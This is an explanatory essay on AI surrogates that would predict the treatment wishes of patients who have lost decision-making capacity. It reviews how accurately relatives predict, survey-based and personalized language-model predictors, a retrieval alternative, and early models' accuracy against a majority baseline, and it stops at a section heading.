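# AI surrogates: predicting what patients who have lost decision-making capacity would want, and whether the predictions are fair

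## Who decides now when a patient cannot?

An AI surrogate is an algorithm that estimates which treatment a patient would choose if illness or injury had not taken away their ability to decide. Bioethicists have proposed such tools since the 2000s, and researchers have begun to build prototypes. Relatives and doctors already try to work out what the patient would choose, and the tools would become part of that process.

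*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a married 26-year-old who collapses at home. The ambulance crew find her in cardiac arrest and resuscitate her, but lack of oxygen has severely injured her brain. Six months later she has barely recovered, and her doctors diagnose a persistent vegetative state, in which a patient may open her eyes but shows no sign of awareness. The doctors ask her family whether to continue the artificial nutrition and hydration she depends on or withdraw it and let her die. S left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

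S has lost decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. A person can have capacity for one decision but not for another. Someone with moderate dementia may be unable to weigh the risks of heart surgery but still able to say which daughter should speak for her, whereas S can do neither.

Before her collapse, S could have made an advance directive, a document that states treatment wishes or names someone to decide later. Directives often deal with cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions, electric shocks and assisted breathing that staff use when a heart stops. Staff normally attempt CPR unless the patient's chart contains a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order. To help now, S's directive would have had to cover tube feeding in a vegetative state, which few 26-year-olds think about.

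When a patient without capacity has left no directive, a human surrogate (a relative, friend or appointed agent) decides for them. Most US states rank relatives in a fixed order (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*), and other countries have their own rules. Doctors can use a ranking to decide whom to ask first, but not to determine who is right about S.

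Under the substituted judgment standard, a surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. S's husband therefore has to put aside whether he can bear to lose her and ask what she would say if she could. If nobody can establish the patient's wishes with any confidence, the best interests standard applies, and the surrogate should choose what is best for the patient, without presuming that keeping her alive is best.

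Falling back on the patient's best interests often doesn't help the family much. In many of these cases no single option is medically superior, as Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, so the choice again depends on the patient's values, in particular how she would trade length of life against its quality.

Some ethicists would let the family's well-being count even against what the patient wanted. Earp and colleagues note, though, that most people already consider their families when they choose treatment for themselves, so such conflicts may be uncommon. Surrogates don't reliably put the patient's wishes first. US physicians largely agree that surrogates should put those wishes ahead of the patient's best interests, yet in a study of mostly white, educated American women acting as surrogates, 78% focused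 more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. Both findings appear in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*.

S is much younger than most patients in her position. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reports that hospitalized older adults need a surrogate at least half the time, and that 57.2% of the decisions surrogates made for them concerned life-sustaining care. In intensive care, most deaths follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment, and very few of the patients can take part in that decision.

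### How accurately relatives predict

The standard estimate is that surrogates correctly predict a patient's choice 68% of the time. It comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006), which pooled 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 hypothetical scenarios and 19,526 paired answers.

All 16 studies used roughly the same method. Researchers described a scenario to a person who still had capacity and asked whether they would want a particular treatment. They separately asked the surrogate to predict the person's answer, then counted the matches. In one scenario, a stroke has left you in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks you are unlikely to wake. Would you want the staff to try to revive you if your heart stopped? More than 90% of the scenarios involved a treatment necessary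 to save or sustain life.

Researchers use invented scenarios because they cannot ask patients who have already lost capacity what they want. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that this method overstates surrogates' accuracy, because a daughter filling in a questionnaire is calmer and has less medical information to digest than one waiting outside an intensive care unit. This is plausible, but it remains a conjecture because checking it would require answers from those same patients.

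Whether 68% accuracy is good depends on the comparison. Earp and colleagues describe surrogates as only slightly better than chance when the medically right course is unclear. That seems harsh as a description of the pooled figure, since random guessing on yes-or-no questions would score 50%. But chance is the wrong comparison when most people want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 pairs considered whether the patient should get a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. Surrogates were right for 192 of the 200 patients (96%), but 195 patients wanted the drug, so answering "yes" every time would have been more accurate.

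Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Surrogates also said "yes" 195 times, so two unrelated sets of answers in those proportions would agree about 95.1% of the time (0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.951). Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is then (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. Across the study's four scenarios, surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time, and kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18. Raw agreement percentages, including the 68%, therefore mix what relatives know about the patient with what anyone could guess from the base rate, the share of people who hold a given wish.

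Later work has found similar accuracy. Clayton and colleagues reviewed studies whose scenarios included dementia or other cognitive impairment, and found a median accuracy of 71%, with about half of the studies between 64% and 75%. The variation matters more than the median. One study in their table reports 99% accuracy, but only for treatment in the patient's current state of health. Another, by Bravo in 2017, found surrogates 71% accurate about severe dementia and 36% accurate about stroke.

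The 2006 review found that surrogates predicted no better when they had talked with the patient beforehand or when the patient had chosen them. Clayton and colleagues are more hopeful and count five articles in which some form of planning or discussion went with better predictions. In Sulmasy's 1998 study of 300 pairs, for example, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had spoken in detail about end-of-life care. But in Moorman's 2008 study of 2,750 pairs, discussion made surrogates less likely to be unsure and no less likely to be wrong. The largest improvement came in a trial of only 14 pairs, where all the surrogates who saw a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who heard only a verbal description. Detailed conversations probably help somewhat, but the studies that found large effects are too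 small to rely on.

### Projection

One explanation for the errors is that surrogates project their own wishes onto the patient. *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions* (Marks and Arkes, 2008) looked only at wrong predictions by surrogates of seriously ill hospital patients, and compared each with what the surrogate wanted for the patient. The two matched in 62.5% of the 144 wrong predictions about CPR or a DNR order, and in 88.4% of the 294 about extending life or relieving pain.

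With two options, a surrogate's own wish would match a wrong guess about half the time by chance. The CPR result is therefore fairly weak evidence, while 88.4% is hard to explain by chance. Even then, the guess could have influenced the wish rather than the reverse. A son who wrongly believes that his father wants only comfort may come to want that for him because of the belief.

Experiments get around the problem by controlling what people know about the patient. In *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024) surveyed US adults in 2021 about an unconscious 85-year-old whose spouse had to choose between life-extending treatment and comfort care. When the patient had been unsure what he or she wanted, respondents were more likely to choose what they would want themselves. This may not be a serious fault, because a respondent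 who knows nothing about a stranger's wishes has few better guides than their own.

Nicholas led a larger experiment, published in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2026, with nearly 6,000 US adults. Each considered one patient with dementia and one without. Respondents favored life-sustaining treatment for 21.5% of the patients with dementia and 39.8% of the others, and those who would want such treatment themselves recommended it more often, according to Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026). Pieters (2026), in *Study Finds Dementia Influences Decisions About Life-Sustaining Treatment*, gives the breakdown by advance directive:

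| Advance directive | Recommended life-sustaining treatment, patient with dementia | Recommended life-sustaining treatment, patient without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 38.9% |
| Requests life-sustaining treatment | 41.0% | 66.3% |
| Requests comfort-focused care | 7.6% | 14.4% |

In the middle row, the patient with dementia had asked in writing for life-sustaining treatment, but respondents did not recommend it in 59% of those scenarios. They overrode requests for comfort care far less often. The vignettes gave no odds of survival and did not indicate how severe the dementia was, so respondents may have assumed the worst. They were also recommending a decision for a fictional patient, not predicting the wishes of someone they knew well. Still, the numbers fit well with Nicholas's interpretation that assumptions about life with dementia shape these choices.

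Real couples seem to do a little better. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. Surrogates also make mistakes unrelated to projection. They often interpret a doctor's prognosis too optimistically, and they may remember the patient as more independent than he or she was before falling ill, as the review *End-of-Life Care Decision-Making in Stroke* describes.

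### The strain on surrogates

Relatives are often distressed when they make these guesses. Among 48 surrogates of critically ill patients in *Evaluation of a Tablet-Based Emotion Regulation Intervention for Surrogate Decision-Makers*, 62.5% reported moderate to severe anxiety symptoms and a third reported moderate to severe depressive symptoms. Slightly over half said they had discussed end-of-life care with the patient, but two thirds had never discussed CPR and 83% had never discussed artificial nutrition, the treatment at issue for S.

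The sample is small, and the burden of deciding is difficult to separate from the burden of the illness, since having a wife or father in intensive care is frightening whether or not one has to decide anything. Shalowitz and colleagues found in 2007 that the few studies that directly examined the question could not show whether making the decision harmed families on balance or helped them through a loss. Earp and colleagues stress that surrogates may be strained by feeling solely responsible for a life-or-death judgment about someone they love, with little information to go on.

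### What advance directives can and cannot do

Much of this guessing would be unnecessary if patients wrote their wishes down, but most people never do. Some have not got round to it, and others would rather not decide. In *Older patients and intensive care*, about half of the patients lacked the cognitive function to answer questions about life-sustaining measures. Of those who could answer, 35.7% had never thought about such measures, and 73.1% preferred to leave the decision to somebody else, naming doctors and family equally often. The review *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* reports that most older Korean and Japanese adults also prefer relatives to decide.

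People disagree about whether directives help those who do write them. Supporters expect them to spare surrogates a rushed decision and to bring care closer to what the patient wanted. The 2026 experiment partly supports this view, since a request for treatment raised the share of respondents recommending it by 25 to 27 percentage points. Skeptics say that advance care planning, the wider practice of discussing and recording wishes early, has failed in good studies to improve care at the end of life. Nicholas and colleagues find the evidence variable, with many studies small or limited to one site. They write that a directive can fail because the patient's preferences change, the document doesn't fit the illness that arrives, or nobody has explained it to the family and the doctors. Hospitals also make errors. In a multicenter study cited in *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically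 ill patients*, the orders in the medical record agreed with patients' expressed preferences only 30.2% of the time.

The deeper problem is that a directive records what a healthy person predicts they would want, and people adapt to disability. Healthy people often say they would refuse aggressive treatment if they became severely disabled, but once disabled, they find they can cope with the life they have.

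A patient without capacity is called unrepresented if they have no human surrogate and no usable advance directive. The American Geriatrics Society adopted the term in *Making Medical Treatment Decisions for Unrepresented Older Adults* (2024) to replace "unbefriended", which it considered less neutral and less accurate. The change is sensible because a patient may have friends whom no rule recognizes as surrogates. In the *Older patients and intensive care* survey, 63.1% of participants lived alone and nearly a third did not report having children. Both circumstances make it easier to become unrepresented, though neither makes a person so. Substituted judgment is difficult for these patients because the people deciding may never have heard them speak.

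### The gap

Shalowitz and colleagues concluded in 2006 that surrogates' accuracy in predicting patients' wishes could not justify relying on them, and called for research into other ways of predicting what patients want. AI surrogates are one proposed way. They would use surveys of other people, medical records or the patient's own words to produce an estimate that does not depend on what a frightened relative hopes for. This estimate would add to the views of S's husband and parents, and for an unrepresented patient it might be the only one available.

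An algorithm's predictions, like those of relatives, lack a ground truth, a correct answer to score them against. Earp and colleagues point out that the patient may have left no record of her wishes and that doctors cannot ask her now. If they withhold treatment, she may die before they can ask. Even if she recovers, what she says then may differ from what she would have said before. Researchers therefore rely on the method that produced the 68% figure. They put hypothetical scenarios to people who still have capacity and compare their answers with the predictions.

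## How would an algorithm estimate a patient's wishes?

Researchers test relatives with hypothetical scenarios, which can also supply the data for a prediction. *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (Rid and Wendler, 2014) describes how to build a Patient Preference Predictor (PPP) from a large public survey, an idea Wendler had suggested with other colleagues in 2007. Later proposals replace the survey with medical records or the patient's own writing. The most recent one searches that writing for things the patient said instead of making a prediction.

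### Surveying the public

To build a patient preference predictor (PPP), researchers would survey a representative sample of adults in a country such as the United States. Each person would answer 110 to 130 questions. Most would be about the respondent, including their age, education, religion, attitudes towards death and experience of intensive care. Six would cover general goals, such as whether to prolong life even if its quality falls. For the rest, respondents would imagine 10 to 20 scenarios in which they had lost decision-making capacity, and state whether they would want treatment and how strongly they feel about it.

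Rid and Wendler would describe each scenario by how badly the patient's thinking is impaired, how burdensome and risky the treatment is, what condition it might leave the patient in, how likely each outcome is, and how long it would last. For example, a respondent might imagine being unconscious and facing a very burdensome treatment, with a good chance of a normal lifespan in good health, a low chance of 6 to 12 months in poor condition, and a slight chance of death. Without the treatment, they would receive palliative care and die. People's answers depend heavily on what a treatment is likely to achieve, but some older questionnaires left this out and asked about named treatments, such as gallbladder surgery for someone with Alzheimer's disease.

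A statistical model then relates the answers to the characteristics. Rid and Wendler leave the choice of method open, but a standard one for yes-or-no answers is logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that a person wants the treatment, each x is a characteristic such as age, and the computer finds the weights b that best fit the survey answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25% of women of S's age and education would want tube feeding in a vegetative state, or odds of 1 to 3. If being very religious doubles the odds, and S was very religious, her odds become 2 to 3, or a probability of 40%.

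In the hospital, staff would pick the survey scenario closest to S's situation, enter her characteristics and read off the probability. In their 2024 paper, Earp and colleagues imagine that a PPP shows that most young women of S's background would not want tube feeding to continue. Her husband and parents would then know what most people like S want and how many want the opposite, but not which group S belongs to.

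Rid and Wendler have some grounds for optimism, because in earlier studies the average person's preferences predicted patients' choices about as well as relatives did. But a PPP would still need relatives for some of its inputs. If S's religiousness matters, her husband and parents may also disagree about how religious she is, and each may project their own faith onto her. The survey would also miss any predictor that nobody thought to ask about. Rid and Wendler's example is pet ownership, which might correlate with wanting maximal treatment. Recruitment is probably a harder problem, because people who refuse to think about death are unlikely to complete a long questionnaire about it, and they are also the least likely to have left an advance directive.

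### Learning from medical records

Lamanna and Byrne (2018), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Augment Medical Decision Making?*, proposed an "autonomy algorithm" that would learn from choices patients had made. In their example, brain cancer has left a patient unable to speak, and a doctor wants to know whether the patient would accept a risky operation that might restore speech. The algorithm would learn from the health records of people with tumors who faced a similarly risky operation but could still answer for themselves.

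For each of those people, the input is a long list of facts: age, marital status, ethnicity, earlier treatments and their side effects, wishes that staff wrote down, and previous medical choices. Machine learning finds the combinations of these facts that best predict whether a person agreed to surgery. Developers can then run the model on the record of the patient who cannot speak to estimate the probability that this patient would agree.

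Researchers would not have to guess which facts matter, and they could use the same method for other decisions without running a new survey. Lamanna and Byrne acknowledge two strong assumptions, that developers can access the records of a whole population and that a machine can interpret them. The second assumption is more plausible now than in 2018 because language models can extract information from doctors' free-text notes.

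Lamanna and Byrne would add social media data. If people who "like" the Death with Dignity National Center on Facebook more often prefer comfort-focused care, a patient's "like" would raise the estimated probability that she wants such care, even if she had never discussed the subject. This might work because one study they cite found that an algorithm using only Facebook "likes" judged people's personalities better than their spouses did, and personality seems to predict treatment preferences at the end of life. But an inference with that many steps could easily lose most of its accuracy.

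Real choices, unlike survey answers, reflect doctors' influence. In a study of localized prostate cancer, the best predictor of a man's treatment was the specialty of the doctor he consulted. Men who saw urologists mostly chose surgery, and men who saw radiation oncologists mostly chose radiotherapy. An algorithm trained on these records would predict surgery with high confidence for anyone who saw a urologist. Lamanna and Byrne recognize the problem, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that the algorithm is "truly patient centered" because no doctor or relative gives it an opinion, since the data already contain doctors' opinions. Some recorded choices may not be the patient's at all, because orders in the chart often differ from what patients said they wanted.

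S's case is even harder for this design. The brain cancer example works because some patients with the same illness can still answer, but nobody in a persistent vegetative state can. Their records mostly contain decisions that relatives and doctors made. A model trained on them would predict what families decide, which the design was meant to improve on. Developers could look for directives or recorded conversations instead, but these are scarce, and the record of a healthy 26-year-old may contain little beyond vaccinations and a few prescriptions. The design looks better suited to older patients with long medical histories who face common decisions, such as whether to have CPR.

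Research by Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and its Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, focuses on CPR. His 2025 paper, *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, lists the data an AI surrogate could use: health records, earlier treatment choices, clinical notes, readings from wearable devices, recorded conversations and possibly the messages, posts and purchases that make up the patient's digital footprint. The surrogate might estimate a 90% probability that comfort care fits the patient's wishes and show the notes behind the estimate, such as a stated wish to avoid a breathing machine.

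This work is still at the research stage. Ahmad's paper discusses how such a system should behave but reports no trained model or trial with patients. Ahmad wrote in October 2025 that ethical and technical limitations had so far kept AI surrogates out of clinical practice, and accepted that the right conclusion might eventually be not to use them. Six months later, Earp and colleagues were still working on their own prototype. They also described a proof of concept that Starke and colleagues had built with other machine-learning methods.

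### Training a model on one person

Ahmad expects models based on a particular patient's data to do much better than models of whole populations. Earp and colleagues had proposed a similar model in 2024, the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor (P4). They describe it as a "digital psychological twin" that doctors and relatives could question about treatment.

A P4 would start from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. A language model takes some text and calculates how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. Developers train the model on an enormous quantity of text, repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. To produce an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats.

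Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller collection of text, here S's. Her vocabulary, turns of phrase and frequently expressed opinions become more probable. The model keeps most of what it learned before, so it can still write about tube feeding even if S never did. Developers can give some material more influence by training on it more times. Earp and colleagues suggest training more times on medical questionnaires than on, for example, shopping history.

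A personalized patient preference predictor (P4) could draw on what the person has written, such as emails and posts, perhaps along with earlier treatment decisions and transcripts of conversations with doctors. People could also answer questions about hypothetical treatment while they still have capacity. A game-like series of forced choices might bring out values they find hard to put into words. If a patient has done none of this, relatives could answer questions about her after she loses capacity. Developers could also build the P4 on a model trained on survey answers or health records from the population, instead of a general-purpose model. This would combine the P4 with a patient preference predictor (PPP), which uses population data.

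For S, only the emails, the posts and her relatives' answers would be available. The doctors could use the P4 to predict whether she would want tube feeding, how much she would want her family to decide for her, and how sure she would be about either. Earp and colleagues imagine it indicating a high chance that S would want feeding to continue, although most women like her would not. The best argument for a P4 is that if S's views were unusual for her age and background, a PPP would mispredict her wishes, however large its survey.

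Earp and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can sound equally confident whether or not it has good grounds for an answer, and they want a P4 to calculate and report its uncertainty. A simple approach would be to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer, but this measures only the model's consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong about S.

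Developers can also personalize a model without fine-tuning it, by putting information about the person into the prompt, the text the model receives along with the question. Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind did this with 1,052 people. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for two hours about their life and opinions. The researchers then gave a language model each transcript and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, as that person would.

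Earp and colleagues (2026) suggest that a similar interview about medical values could produce a P4, and that 85% accuracy would be much better than most relatives manage. But in the Stanford study, the model agreed with participants about 85% as often as the participants agreed with their own answers from two weeks earlier. If participants repeated 80% of their answers, for instance, the model would have matched 68% of their answers (0.85 × 0.80). The 68% figure for relatives has no such adjustment, so comparing it directly with 85% makes the model look better than it should.

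S never gave an interview, so her family would have to put her messages in the prompt instead. Years of messages may not fit, because models accept only a limited amount of text at once. Developers could first search the messages for relevant passages and give the model only those.

### Showing what the patient said

Marchegiani (2026), a researcher at Oxford, proposes in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that the algorithm only search for the patient's own statements. This design, called the Patient Preference Retriever, shows the statements word for word to relatives and doctors, who then interpret them.

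The software would collect S's messages, posts and records and divide them into short passages, each labeled with its date and source. A second program, called an embedding model, would then convert each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors even if they share no words, so a search about life support can find a message about being "hooked up to machines".

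A doctor then types in the question, and a language model rewrites it as two opposing statements. For S they might be "I want tube feeding if I am in a vegetative state" and "I do not want tube feeding if I am in a vegetative state". The software turns these into vectors too and compares them with every stored passage. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

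similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity has a maximum of 1, for vectors that point in the same direction. The software shows the passages closest to each statement in two lists, for and against, with dates and links to the originals.

Marchegiani illustrates the result with an invented patient, Alice, whom a car crash has left unconscious and brain-damaged. One list contains a 2021 email to her sister about not wanting to live attached to machines. The other contains a Facebook comment from the same year, saying it would be terrible to withdraw life support while there was still hope. For S, the search might find a message to her husband supporting one choice and a message to her parents supporting the other. These messages might explain the disagreement but wouldn't settle it. The search would also expose more of her private life than a P4 would, along with the private lives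 of the people she wrote to.

The search is not entirely neutral, because something has to decide which list each passage belongs in. The two opposing statements about tube feeding differ by only a couple of words, so their vectors will probably be close together and the search will return many of the same passages for both. Marchegiani mentions that a language model could judge relevance instead. This might sort the passages better, but the family would again be relying on a model's interpretation. The search can also miss a passage, which is less dangerous than inventing an answer, and Marchegiani would warn users about this.

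### Does predicting words predict wishes?

In 2024 Earp and colleagues argued that because the main function of language models is prediction, these models should be able to predict medical preferences if given good enough data. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, objects that this doesn't follow. Climate models also exist to make predictions, but nobody would expect one to predict medical preferences, however much data it had. Sharadin asks why training a model to predict the next token, in particular, should make it able to do so.

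The comparison weakens the argument as Earp and colleagues stated it, but it exaggerates the gap. S's messages might contain information about her values, which measurements of the atmosphere do not. To predict how she would finish a sentence about being kept alive, a model has to learn something about what she thinks of it. Models that learned mostly by predicting text can also translate and write working programs, so the training task is a poor guide to what a model can do.

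That still doesn't show that they can predict wishes about treatment. Earp and colleagues' 2024 evidence concerned film ratings, survey answers and how people like robots to move, and they conceded that it was "no small leap" from there to life-or-death decisions. By 2026 they could also cite the interview study and Starke's prototype, but agreed that only experiments could settle the question.

What S would write may also differ from what she would choose, because people adapt what they write to the reader. If S always reassured her devout parents that she shared their beliefs, a perfect imitation of her writing would include the reassurance. In one version of Marchegiani's Alice case, Alice belongs to a church that forbids withdrawing life support. She still defends its teaching to her family, but has recently told a close friend that she doubts it. Her statements to her family far outnumber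 her expressions of doubt, so a model fine-tuned on both would probably predict that she wants life support.

Sharadin's other technical worry is that a question's politeness, punctuation or word choice can change a language model's answer. In one experiment, models gave less accurate information when the question suggested that the user was uneducated. If S's husband and her parents each typed in the question in their own words and got different answers, the P4 would add to the dispute.

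Earp and colleagues accept the criticism but reply that people are susceptible to framing too, and that techniques such as combining the answers to many versions of a prompt already show promise. Combining them seems sensible, provided the family also learns how much the answers varied. If half the answers favored tube feeding and half did not, the P4 should report that it has no useful prediction. But stable answers can still be wrong, and fine-tuning can change which prompts work. Developers would therefore have to repeat the checks for each patient after fine-tuning, usually without knowing the correct answers.

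### Is a P4 either unnecessary or misleading?

Marchegiani agrees with Sharadin that generating text is a different task from predicting choices, and argues that a P4 would reliably predict S's choice only if her digital footprint contained evidence about the decision. In that case, her family could look at the evidence directly and would not need the P4. Without such evidence, the P4 would fill the gap with patterns from the general text it learned from, and its prediction would be misleading. For example, if people who order Chinese food and watch horror films happened to refuse life support more often, a P4 might predict from S's meals and films that she would refuse it too.

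The argument that a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) is unnecessary depends partly on what fine-tuning loses. Marchegiani writes that it strips away who the patient was talking to, when, and whether she was joking. Developers could avoid some of this loss by including the date and recipient in the training text. Even then, fine-tuning spreads the patient's messages across the model's parameters, and there is currently no reliable way to trace an answer to the message behind it. Relatives are therefore better off seeing the original message than only the P4's answer.

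Tracing a prediction to its sources matters even more when the patient left no relevant statements. The output of a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) might sound like the patient, so her family could easily mistake a guess based on data about strangers for something she believed. That mistake is less likely with a patient preference predictor (PPP), because its output is plainly a statistic about other people.

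Starke and Jox raise a similar worry, that a P4 could fall back on the majority view in its original training data when the patient held the opposite one. Earp and colleagues reply that this is a technical problem, because the balance between the original data and the patient's depends on choices such as how many layers of the model the developers update and how many passes they make. This reply is fair if S expressed her views and the general data outweighed them. But if she never expressed any, the developers can't recover them by changing these settings.

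They also point out that a P4 can give reasons that people can check, for example that a patient wrote in an email on a certain date that he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. That would help if the email exists, but language models sometimes invent sources. The family would have to find the email themselves, and in looking for it they would already be doing what Marchegiani recommends.

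I think the dilemma is weaker than this makes it sound, because it treats evidence as either present or absent.

The dilemma doesn't account for evidence that is relevant but not decisive. Suppose S never mentioned life support, but often wrote about hating to depend on others, admiring an aunt who lived well with a severe disability, and praying when she was ill. None of these remarks settles whether she would want tube feeding, so a prediction would still be needed. But they are evidence of her values, so a prediction that used them wouldn't be a guess from her taste in films.

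Many weak clues can add up. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic:

final odds = starting odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

Each likelihood ratio (LR) is how much more common a clue is among people who would want the treatment than among people who would not. Suppose the starting probability is the invented 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and there are ten clues, each 1.3 times as common among people who would want tube feeding. Together, the clues multiply the odds by about 13.8 (1.3 to the tenth power), which raises the probability from 25% to 82%. Any one of them alone would raise it to only about 30%.

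The calculation assumes that the clues are independent, but S's probably aren't. Ten posts about her faith may be little more informative than two. Two independent clues would raise the probability to only 36%, so a system that treated all ten as independent would be badly overconfident.

Developers also can't get the likelihood ratios from S's own messages. To learn how much a post about prayer reveals about tube feeding, they need data on other people's posts and wishes. Of the versions that Earp and colleagues propose, the one that fine-tunes a model already trained on population data seems the most promising for this. Marchegiani would object that such a P4 has become a PPP with more inputs and no longer rests on the patient's own values. That is largely right, but it concerns whether using group statistics respects the patient. It doesn't show that the estimate would be inaccurate, and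 Marchegiani concedes in an endnote that accuracy without direct evidence is an empirical question.

Marchegiani's own example relies on weak clues too. The search results for Alice list her organ donor registration as a sign that she might not want life-sustaining treatment, and a remark that her faith is important to her as a sign that she might. Neither mentions life support, so classifying them this way depends on beliefs about what donors and religious people tend to want. The donor registration is also poor evidence because someone can be happy to donate organs after death and still want every treatment beforehand.

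Prediction can be useful even when a patient has answered direct questions. Marchegiani argues that anyone willing to answer a P4's questions about treatment would do better to spend the time writing an advance directive. But directives often fail because they don't cover the illness the patient develops. If S had answered questions about 15 scenarios and none matched her present state, somebody would still have to work out what her answers imply. Rid and Wendler suggest testing such inferences, for example that a person who refuses moderately burdensome treatment would also refuse highly burdensome treatment. Unlike a search tool, which could only display S's answers, a model could make these inferences from them.

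An experiment could show how much the weak clues improve predictions. Researchers would recruit people who still have capacity, collect their messages with permission, and ask them about treatment scenarios. They would then delete every message that discussed medical treatment and test whether a P4 still predicted the answers better than a PPP did. If it didn't, S's family could learn just as much from a survey and a search. Marchegiani wants any P4 compared with the retriever as well as with relatives, and thinks it would need to outperform them by a significant margin to justify the loss of transparency.

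## How accurate are the predictors built so far?

Researchers have so far run simpler tests than that experiment. The most informative one on end-of-life wishes is in Starke and colleagues' *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which presents the first patient preference predictor (PPP) to use machine learning. The data came from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe (SHARE), a large study of older adults. A model had to predict whether each participant would want CPR if their heart or breathing stopped.

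Starke and colleagues trained three models on increasingly personal data. The simplest used demographic facts, and the clinical model used information that a hospital would probably have in its electronic records. The personalized model also used information about what the participants cared about. An AI researcher and an emergency physician discuss the paper in *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, an episode of the podcast Code & Cure. Their examples of this personal information include how important it was to people not to be a burden or die alone, how often they prayed, and how lonely they were.

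The researchers scored the models by fivefold cross-validation. They divided the participants into five groups, trained a model on four of them and used it to predict the answers of the fifth, repeating this until each group had been the test group once. Each model was therefore scored only on people whose answers were not in its training data. The best average accuracy was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points.

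All three models did better than the participants' own partners. Code & Cure puts the partners' accuracy at around 58%, based on about 800 participants whose partners also took part. This is well below the usual 68% for surrogates, but many partners answered "don't know". If, for example, 15% did so and the researchers scored those answers as errors, the partners who gave an answer would have been right 68% of the time (0.58 / 0.85), only slightly less often than the best model.

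Personal information seems to have improved accuracy less than one might expect. According to the podcast, the demographic model scored above 60% and the personalized model above 70%, and basic facts such as age and sex were stronger predictors than values or medical history. This is encouraging for a patient preference predictor (PPP). According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Rid and Wendler based their proposal on evidence that treatment preferences vary with characteristics such as age, gender, education and religion. The podcast's results are weaker evidence against a personalized patient preference predictor (P4), because a few survey ratings contain much less information about a person than years of messages do.

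### The majority baseline

Predicting the most common answer for every patient can be more accurate than asking relatives, as it was in the stroke study. The accuracy of this method, called the majority baseline, is the share of people who gave that answer, and a useful predictor has to exceed it.

For the Swiss data, a good estimate of the baseline comes from Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*. They analyzed 1,469 people aged 58 and over who answered the Swiss SHARE questionnaire in 2019 and 2020, and 65.2% wanted CPR. Starke and colleagues probably used the same round of the survey, with fewer exclusions, so always predicting "yes" would have scored about 65%. The share of the baseline's errors that the best model removes is then

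(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline) = (0.706 − 0.652) / (1 − 0.652) ≈ 0.16

The model makes about one-sixth fewer mistakes than answering "yes" for everyone would. With 1,811 participants, the margin of error on its 70.6% accuracy is about two percentage points, so the improvement is probably real, but it is small. The demographic model may not have beaten the baseline at all. The partners were right 58% of the time, less often than if they had always answered "yes".

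Smucker and colleagues had already found in 2000 that the most common preference predicted older patients' choices about life-sustaining treatment as well as their chosen surrogates did. Houts and colleagues, who followed older outpatients' preferences over time, reached the same conclusion in their 2002 paper "The Majority Rules". Outperforming relatives is therefore not enough to show that an algorithm captures anything specific to the individual patient.

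The most common answer also depends on the question and on who answers it. The Swiss survey asked about cardiac or respiratory arrest without describing the person's condition, and 84.8% of respondents were in good health or better. In most other surveys, which specify a condition such as terminal cancer or advanced dementia, people largely refuse CPR, according to Vilpert, Meier and colleagues' *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life* (2023). In *Misconceptions and do-not-resuscitate preferences of healthcare professionals commonly involved in cardiopulmonary resuscitations*, 54.6% of the Swiss professionals surveyed would want a DNR order for themselves, so predicting that everyone wants CPR would be wrong for most of them.

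A model trained only on healthy people's answers to the general question would have no data showing that the same people might refuse CPR if they had advanced dementia. It also wouldn't be much help to S's family, who have to decide about tube feeding.

### Learning from a person's own choices

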